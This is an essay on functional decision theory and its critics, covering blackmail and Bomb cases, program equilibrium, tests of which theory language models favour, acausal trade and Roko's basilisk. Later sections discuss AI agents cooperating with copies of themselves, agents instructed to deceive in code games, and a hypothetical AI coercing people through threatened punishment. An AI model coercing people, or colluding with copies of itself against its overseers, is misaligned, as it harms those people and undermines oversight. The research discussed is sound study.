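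A refuser who is holding the letter knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will lose her a million dollars, but she refuses anyway. In Schwarz's sharper version, the blackmailer demands only $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, and you are certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing won't deter anybody. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." A reader of his post objected that a follower of FDT would pay too, if the demand were small enough compared with the blackmailer's error rate. That is correct, but with $1,000,000 at stake, FDT recommends paying the $1 only if the blackmailer errs more than one time in a million, and Schwarz's objection needs just one possible blackmailer who errs less often than that. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from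 neutral premises.

Schwarz has another way to build agents who don't give in to blackmail. If an agent is so proud that she would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than submit, CDT itself recommends refusing. Similarly, CDT can recommend cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma if the agent cares about the other player. Such agents would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises.

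This is a plausible account of why people resist threats, but a less convincing substitute for FDT. To refuse in mechanical blackmail, she would have to value her pride at more than $999,000, and she would then refuse no matter how often the blackmailer made mistakes, whereas a follower of FDT starts paying once mistakes become common. Defenders of FDT also object that giving the agent new desires replaces the problem with a different one, as it does for the twins. Schwarz can reply that he was asking which agents do well in a world like ours, and that an engineer is free to choose their desires.

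### From precommitment to action

Yudkowsky and Soares defend these verdicts with arguments from precommitment, the value of information, and the utility that agents achieve. Most of their opponents accept the starting point of the precommitment argument, which is that followers of CDT and EDT, if given notice before the prediction is made, would bind themselves to leave the $1,000, pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer. As with the opaque box, Yudkowsky and Soares then move from binding oneself to predictably acting as though one had. An agent who follows FDT therefore doesn't need the resources and foresight that real precommitments require.

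Yudkowsky and Soares add that a correct theory should endorse its own use. A follower of CDT who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for problems where the prediction had already been made. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time.

Critics mostly object to inferring that an act is rational from the benefits of committing to it in advance. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, grants that it is beneficial to be disposed to refuse blackmail, but denies that refusing is therefore rational. Suppose that everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes you only if it predicts that thirty years later you will painfully cut off your own leg for no further benefit. You wake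 up, and thirty years pass. Under FDT, you should cut off the leg. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, but the sacrifice is much greater and there is no driver to be grateful to. This makes it a good test of whether people who would pay the driver are moved by FDT's reasoning or by a sense of obligation.

The same blogger, omnizoid, had argued over a similar case with Heighn, who defends FDT on LessWrong. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* reports Heighn's position that asking what kind of agent to be is the same as asking what to do in a given situation, because an agent can do something only if her decision procedure selects it. On Heighn's view, the procedure also decides inside the predictor's head, before the agent exists or wakes. omnizoid answers that people make decisions only after they exist, and by then no choice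 can affect whether they do. Heighn's equivalence is true of what the agent will do, but the two disagree about which facts she should hold fixed when she evaluates the alternatives, and the equivalence doesn't settle that.

The argument from the value of information starts from a widely accepted principle in economics that a fully rational agent never expects free information to make her worse off. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem, because she would take only one box if she couldn't see inside them. This is awkward for EDT but not for CDT, whose followers take both boxes with or without a blindfold. The principle also normally assumes that the facts don't depend on how the agent would respond to learning them, whereas here the predictor decides whether to fill the box by predicting that response. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the other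 two arguments get their force from the argument from utility.

### Who gets the most utility?

Proponents of FDT argue from utility that its followers nearly always see a full box, while followers of CDT and EDT nearly always see an empty one, so FDT gets people more of what they want. They add that any parent would be glad to hear that their daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

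*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* disputes the measure of success. MacAskill says Yudkowsky and Soares shift between the utility an agent gets over her life, the average she would get if she met one problem repeatedly, her expected utility at some unstated moment, and her utility in worlds other than her own. The results depend on which one they mean. A parent who already knew what was in the boxes would want their daughter to follow CDT. Schwarz notes that CDT wins every time if the situation is held fixed. Its followers get $1,000 more than one-boxers whether box B is full or empty, and they avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. (The empty-box comparison doesn't count against FDT in the version above, since FDT's followers also take both boxes when box B is empty.) FDT does better only when the comparison includes how often each kind of agent ends up in each situation.

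Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Schwarz replies that the whole dispute is about what "depends" means. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payout also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect. MacAskill adds that a claim about a class of problems nobody can define is weak support for a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a game that makes fairness hard to define. It punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The game looks fair because only acts count, yet that agent always loses and followers of other theories might win.

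In Schwarz's Procreation case, you are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. You would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against procreating, you would probably never have been born. So if you follow FDT, you have children and are miserable, while a follower of CDT stays childless and content.

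Heighn calls this unfair because the story fixes the father's theory as FDT, which harms only followers of FDT. If every agent's father had followed her own theory, most of the contented followers of CDT would not exist. omnizoid replies that the only question is what to do now, and that followers of CDT do better. Another reader found the story inconsistent, since the father's own existence could not have depended on his choice in the same way unless the grandfather had faced it too, and so on back. Schwarz answers that the agent need only have *reason to believe* that her father faced the same choice. The case does show that FDT can require an agent to make a sacrifice for benefits that came from someone else's use of the theory, but whether she should make it is as disputed as whether the rescued hitchhiker should pay.

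The 2017 paper doesn't define the best policy. Demski, in the comments on MacAskill's post, defines it as the one with the highest expected utility according to the prior, meaning the probabilities that generate the decision problem. This standard is exact in single-player games drawn as a tree of chance events and moves. It also removes the need to define fairness, because a game tree attaches payoffs to moves, not to the theory behind them. Demski admits that the definition doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic.

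MacAskill objects that the standard gets simple cases wrong. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He says that, by your prior, you should choose avocado. Demski replies that, even by the prior, the policy "take whichever I turn out to like" beats "always take avocado". This answers the sandwich example and shows that a follower of FDT can learn from experience. Her choices can differ from an ordinary learner's when how she would respond to evidence affects what evidence she is likely to get, or what she receives in branches where the evidence is different.

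### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known counterexample is one of those cases. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note in which she wrote that she had predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

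Under CDT and EDT, you take Right and pay the $100. Under FDT, MacAskill says, you take Left. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Right costs $100 for certain, while taking Left carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. People who drive across town to save $100 accept a far larger chance of a horrible death.

But you are not choosing in advance, and you can see the bomb. MacAskill proposes that when you are certain what situation you are in and what each act would bring, you should choose the act with the highest payoff. He calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs and thinks any plausible theory must respect it. A follower of FDT violates it when she leaves $1,000 beside a box she can see is full, as does a purely selfish hitchhiker who pays, but in Bomb she dies as a result.

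Demski compares the complaint to that of a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. On this view, a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and agents should be judged on that whole process. But the analogy has a weak point, because the gambler can't take back her stake after the dice land, whereas the person facing the bomb can still pay $100 and live. Defenders of the analogy need to show why she should treat her choice as already committed.

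Another commenter pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb in Left, it took Left, and you can adopt the policy "Left if there is no bomb, Right if there is". The real bomb then means that the predictor has erred, and you take Right even under an updateless theory. MacAskill's verdict follows only if the simulation also saw a bomb. In that case you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you care only about whoever "you" are, you should still take Right, since that saves your life if you are real and loses you nothing if you are simulated. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness directly, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter considered this a real problem for applying the theory to humans. Bentham's Bulldog rejects this line of reply by stipulating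 that the simulation isn't conscious, so you know you aren't the simulation.

### Acts and policies

MacAskill suspects that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". On his reading, CDT and EDT assess acts directly, while FDT assesses them by whether they conform to the best decision procedure. He prefers what he calls Global CDT, which applies CDT separately to everything, including acts and character. On that view, one should pay the blackmailer, but one should also be the sort of person who refuses, as long as being that sort of person has good effects.

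This view keeps much of FDT's appeal and lets you take Right in Bomb. But it gives the refuser no credit if the prediction was made before she could do anything about her character. Demski says one could equally evaluate the output of an algorithm on given inputs, which comes close to FDT. He sees no reason to welcome a theory on which the best people predictably act wrongly, and wants the best procedures, policies and acts to agree. MacAskill finds it no more paradoxical for these to differ than for a utilitarian to do more good by keeping promises than by calculating each time.

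A reader of omnizoid's post suggested dropping the word "rational" and asking instead what the most useful thing to do in this situation is, and what the most useful decision algorithm would do in it. Much of the dispute then looks verbal. Replies to Bentham's Bulldog in 2026 moved in a similar direction. One approach, a "pragmatic" FDT, tries to build well-defined variants of the theory. It treats a predictor who asks what you *would* do as another player in a game, where a response that leaves you worse off in one branch can get you a better outcome in the others. Another approach treats FDT as a theory of commitment, in which you resolve now, once and for all, to do whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do. Causal theorists can accept that resolution for predictions not yet made and still call the later sacrifice irrational.

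The commitment reading does not cover a person who never made the resolution. She opens her eyes, sees the bomb, and says that since she did not bind herself, she may as well pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take Left whether or not she made the resolution. The commenter who had asked what the simulation saw imagined her giving this argument for paying, and was "not sure how to reply" unless someone could show that her selfish values were mistaken.

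## AI agents that are copied or predicted, and cooperation without contact

A person almost never meets an exact copy of herself or anyone who can predict her nearly perfectly, but a program easily can, because anyone who has its file can duplicate it, run it on a trial input or read its code. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that reading one another's source code is an extreme scenario for two humans but trivial for computers. Many AI agents also run on the same language model, so two of them negotiating with each other may face something close to the twin prisoner's dilemma.

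Soares thinks people face such problems all the time too. In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, he calls a situation Newcomblike whenever someone's face, posture or habits reveal information about what she will decide, and others act on it. One of his examples is an interview for a job worth $100,000. A candidate who looks confident gets the job whether she then acts boldly or timidly. A candidate who looks shy doesn't get it, and if she acts boldly she is laughed at, which costs her $10. Once the interview starts, acting timidly can save her $10 and never costs her anything, so a follower of CDT acts timidly. But people who are going to act timidly look shy from the start, so she doesn't get the job.

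*Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* argues instead that cases where the decision rules disagree are rare, and that changing other parts of the problem description often removes the disagreement. The interview partly supports this. A follower of CDT could practise being bold the week before, because practice causes confidence. Soares also grants that people usually cope through reputation and a sense of honour. It is also unclear whether an interviewer who reacts to nerves is predicting the candidate's decision function. The case for taking these problems seriously is stronger for software, where a predictor can run the function.

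### Decision theory in MIRI's agenda

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI argued that aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests requires research on decision theory, and that neither CDT nor EDT describes an ideal that such systems should approximate. They proposed work on choosing whole policies and on logical counterfactuals, the suppositions about a function's output that FDT needs.

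MIRI turned towards policy and public communication in 2024, and the team that worked on this kind of theory left. Some of the work on decision theory and AI has since become experimental. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has a team that tests how well language models reason about Newcomblike problems.

MacAskill doubts that any of the three theories tells us what to code into an AI. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he says the answer will be "far messier" and will depend on facts about the world and on the agent's computing resources. He is probably right about the engineering, but Soares and Fallenstein were looking for an ideal to approximate, and an ideal can be useful even if no machine could compute it. A bigger problem for the original programme is that language models pick up their habits of reasoning in training, rather than having a decision theory installed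 by developers. A theory is therefore more useful for describing and testing those habits than for designing the model.

### Programs that read each other's code

Exact theorems exist for one part of this subject, in which two players each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Each player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its player gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player would do better by submitting a different one.

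The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and a player who replaces hers with a defector lowers her payoff from 2 to 1. But adding a comment to one copy makes both defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. As long as that system proves only truths, nobody can exploit FairBot. It isn't obvious what two FairBots do against each other, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch reports seeing dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked this question, and all of them got it wrong at first.

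They cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If arithmetic proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then arithmetic proves *P*. Let *A* be the claim that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, let *B* be the claim that the second cooperates with the first, and write □ for "arithmetic proves that". The argument then runs as follows:

1. From the programs' code, □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
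2. Therefore, if □*A* and □*B* both hold, *A* and *B* both hold.
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" yields a proof of each, so □(*A* and *B*) implies □*A* and □*B*.
4. Putting these together, □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). Arithmetic can carry out all the reasoning so far.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "*A* and *B*". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

Löb's theorem avoids an endless regress by using a self-referential sentence. For any claim *P*, there is a sentence *S* equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *P*". If *S* is provable, then arithmetic proves this conditional. It also proves that *S* is provable, since the proof can be checked within arithmetic, so it proves *P*. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself. If it also proves that *P* is true whenever *P* is provable, then it proves that *P* holds if *S* is provable. This is equivalent to *S*, so arithmetic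 proves *S*, and therefore *P*.

FairBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and this default matters. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs also swaps what they do. Two FairBots with long enough proof searches cooperate, so two programs that search equally long but cooperate *unless* they can prove the other will defect both defect. If one of these more trusting programs meets a FairBot with the same search limit, it cooperates and FairBot defects. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

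This gives FDT only limited support. FairBot follows a fixed rule and does not compute what would happen if its own function gave a different output, so it does not need the account of logical dependence that FDT lacks. A follower of CDT could also submit FairBot, because submitting it causes the other program to read it and cooperate. She would disagree with FDT only if she were making the decision inside the program, after the other program had already read it.

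### Where program equilibrium runs into trouble

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof, PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector only because there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and one can't prove in arithmetic that no such proof exists without assuming that arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

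No program does best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that rewards or punishes any chosen feature. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an opponent that always defects.

The original FairBot may also have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch limits the proofs to *k* symbols and shows that two copies cooperate once *k* is large enough. Finding an explicit threshold for a given proof system is still an open problem (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). A program can instead simulate its opponent and respond to what it does, occasionally acting without simulating so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

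Practical attempts have been fragile. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Partial access may not help either. Duclaux and colleagues show that if each player can change what her program does without the other side noticing, the only stable outcomes in which each player submits a single program are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

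Even full access to each other's code doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. In games with several good outcomes, players who would each accept any of them still have to agree on one. Barasz and colleagues think it is much harder to imagine three agents agreeing on how to divide a prize, even if they can read each other's code, than two agreeing to cooperate.

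Language models can now read such code quite well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a constant cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time with comments and class names hidden, and 84% with nearly all meaningful names scrambled. This task is easier than predicting a program that is predicting you. In a separate experiment, agents running on Kimi K2 wrote and revised programs after seeing an opponent's previous one. The agents instructed to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents.

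### Which decision theory do language models follow?

A model may reason well about Newcomblike problems without favouring any particular theory, and its stated preference may differ from what it does in a game. In 2024 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset that separates skill from preference. Its capability questions, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, have answers that all sides accept, while its attitude questions cover points on which decision theorists disagree. The researchers tested models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and found that more capable models tended to favour EDT.

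The current version, DTBench, has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Guessing scores 40% on the capability questions, and the authors believe a perfect or nearly perfect score is possible. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, quote Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found the same link between capability and sympathy for EDT.

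The attitude scores need careful interpretation. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses the question of whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that a program will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could say the same. Answers in favour of EDT are ambiguous too, because followers of FDT also take one box and cooperate with copies. The smoking lesion problem can distinguish EDT from FDT. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, reports in its title that models take one box and also smoke ("thirder" refers to an answer to a different puzzle, about probability). FDT recommends this pattern, though the models may have learned the usual answer to each puzzle.

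*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that, when asked directly, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 samples. The main experiment shows how training can change such preferences. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself and scored each of its 16 attempts at a problem against the other attempts. Two cooperators earned 1 point each, and two defectors earned 0. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 and the defector earned 2. If a fraction *p* of the attempts cooperated, a cooperator scored about 2*p* − 1 and a defector about 2*p*, while the average was *p*. The training reinforced above-average attempts, so it favoured defection even though a group that always cooperated would have done better.

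After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. The researchers stress that they chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to observe, and that realistic training might push much more weakly towards CDT. Ordinary reinforcement learning can cause other difficulties in these problems. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that learners which estimate the value of each action can settle only on a policy whose actions are best given that the learner is following that policy. In some environments, these learners never settle on a policy.

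Kundu and colleagues studied behaviour rather than opinions by having nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. The models' reasons for cooperating were mostly selfish, since they rarely appealed to the total welfare of both players.

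That looks like reasoning from correlation, but the models were poor at judging whether a correlation meant anything. Under both EDT and FDT, matching coin tosses or die rolls give no reason to cooperate. Yet when the similarity score supposedly came from such tosses or rolls, only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, recognized it as noise. Even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

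### Acausal trade

Programs that read each other's code still have a physical channel between them. In acausal trade there is none: each agent can only reason about what the other would do. Oesterheld worked out the most ambitious version in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). The argument has five main premises:

1. The universe, or a collection of universes, is so large that it contains many agents who reason much as you do but are forever out of reach.
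2. Many of them want different things from you.
3. You and they care about what happens in distant places, including places you can't affect.
4. Agents can sometimes advance others' goals at a small cost to their own.
5. If you decide to help agents with other goals, this makes it more likely that they decide to help you.

An agent should then act on a compromise between the goals of everyone who reasons this way. Suppose half of these agents want more art and half want less animal suffering. Each can give up one unit of what it wants to produce five units of what the other group wants. Let *r* be the increase in the probability that a typical agent in the other group helps if an agent who wants art helps. With a single partner, helping is worthwhile for the agent who wants art if 5*r* > 1, which means *r* must exceed 20%.

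In a large universe, your choice is also evidence about what the other art-lovers will do, and each of them would also give up one unit by helping. If *s* is the matching increase for them, and the groups are large and equal in size, helping is worthwhile when 5*r* is greater than *s*. So a tiny correlation with the other group can be enough, provided your correlation with your own group is less than five times as strong. Under CDT, both *r* and *s* are zero, so you only lose one unit by helping.

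The first four premises don't depend on a decision theory. The fifth is easiest to defend under EDT, which requires only that your choice be evidence about theirs. FDT has the stricter requirement that their choice depend on the same function as yours. An exact copy would meet this requirement, but a copy with the same goals has nothing to trade. An art-lover and an animal-lover have different goals, so at best they share some part of their reasoning, such as the part that decides whether to join a compromise. FDT could support cooperation if that shared part determines both their choices, but nobody has a method for telling when it does.

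This is also the point most open to sceptics' objections. Two agents may reach the same conclusion for unrelated reasons, and an agent who has thought about acausal trade may be correlated mainly with the few others who have. The large number of agents in the universe doesn't solve this problem by itself, because it multiplies the losses as well as the gains. The ratio of *r* to *s* still matters, and there is no obvious way to estimate it. If people's goals strongly influence how they reason, *r* could be much smaller than *s*.

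You would also have to know what your partners want. Oesterheld suggests looking at how evolution and culture shape values, but our only examples of either come from one planet. An agent who guesses wrong wastes resources on something nobody wanted. This objection is weaker for goals that many kinds of evolved creatures would plausibly share.

Agents without contact can't bargain over the terms of cooperation, even if they know each other's goals. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows that all the cooperators must maximize the same weighted sum of their goals to reach an outcome that can't be improved for one party without harming another. Treutlein suggests that they might independently settle on a standard solution from bargaining theory. That would help only if the same solution seemed natural to all of them, and there are several credible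 ones.

### Commitment races and Roko's basilisk

Bargaining also gives agents a reason to commit too early, a problem that Daniel Kokotajlo described in 2019 as a commitment race. Suppose two agents must divide $10 and get nothing if their demands add up to more. If one irrevocably demands $9 and the other learns of it, the second does best by accepting $1. Each therefore wants to commit first, before learning anything that would make it give way. If both commit to demanding $9, they get nothing. Agents that predict each other can race without communicating, because one that thinks for longer may foresee the other's demand and then have a reason to yield. Updateless reasoning doesn't remove this problem, because it lets each agent ignore the other's commitment. A policy of accepting any reasonably fair division and rejecting the rest might avoid the worst outcomes, but the two agents could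 still disagree about what is fair.

Roko's basilisk is a threat argument based on TDT that the LessWrong user Roko posted in 2010. In it, a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help to create it. The AI can't change the past by punishing them, but people who foresaw the punishment might have helped to avoid it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made it famous. The threat has the same structure as the blackmail that followers of FDT refuse. If the AI correctly predicts that you would not give in, it has no reason to adopt a policy of punishing you, because the policy would use up resources without gaining it any extra help. The argument also requires that people can predict the AI well enough for their choices to depend on its policy, although they know almost nothing about how it would decide. Refusing would not protect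 anyone from an AI that enjoyed punishing people or badly misjudged them, but giving in might not help against such an AI either.
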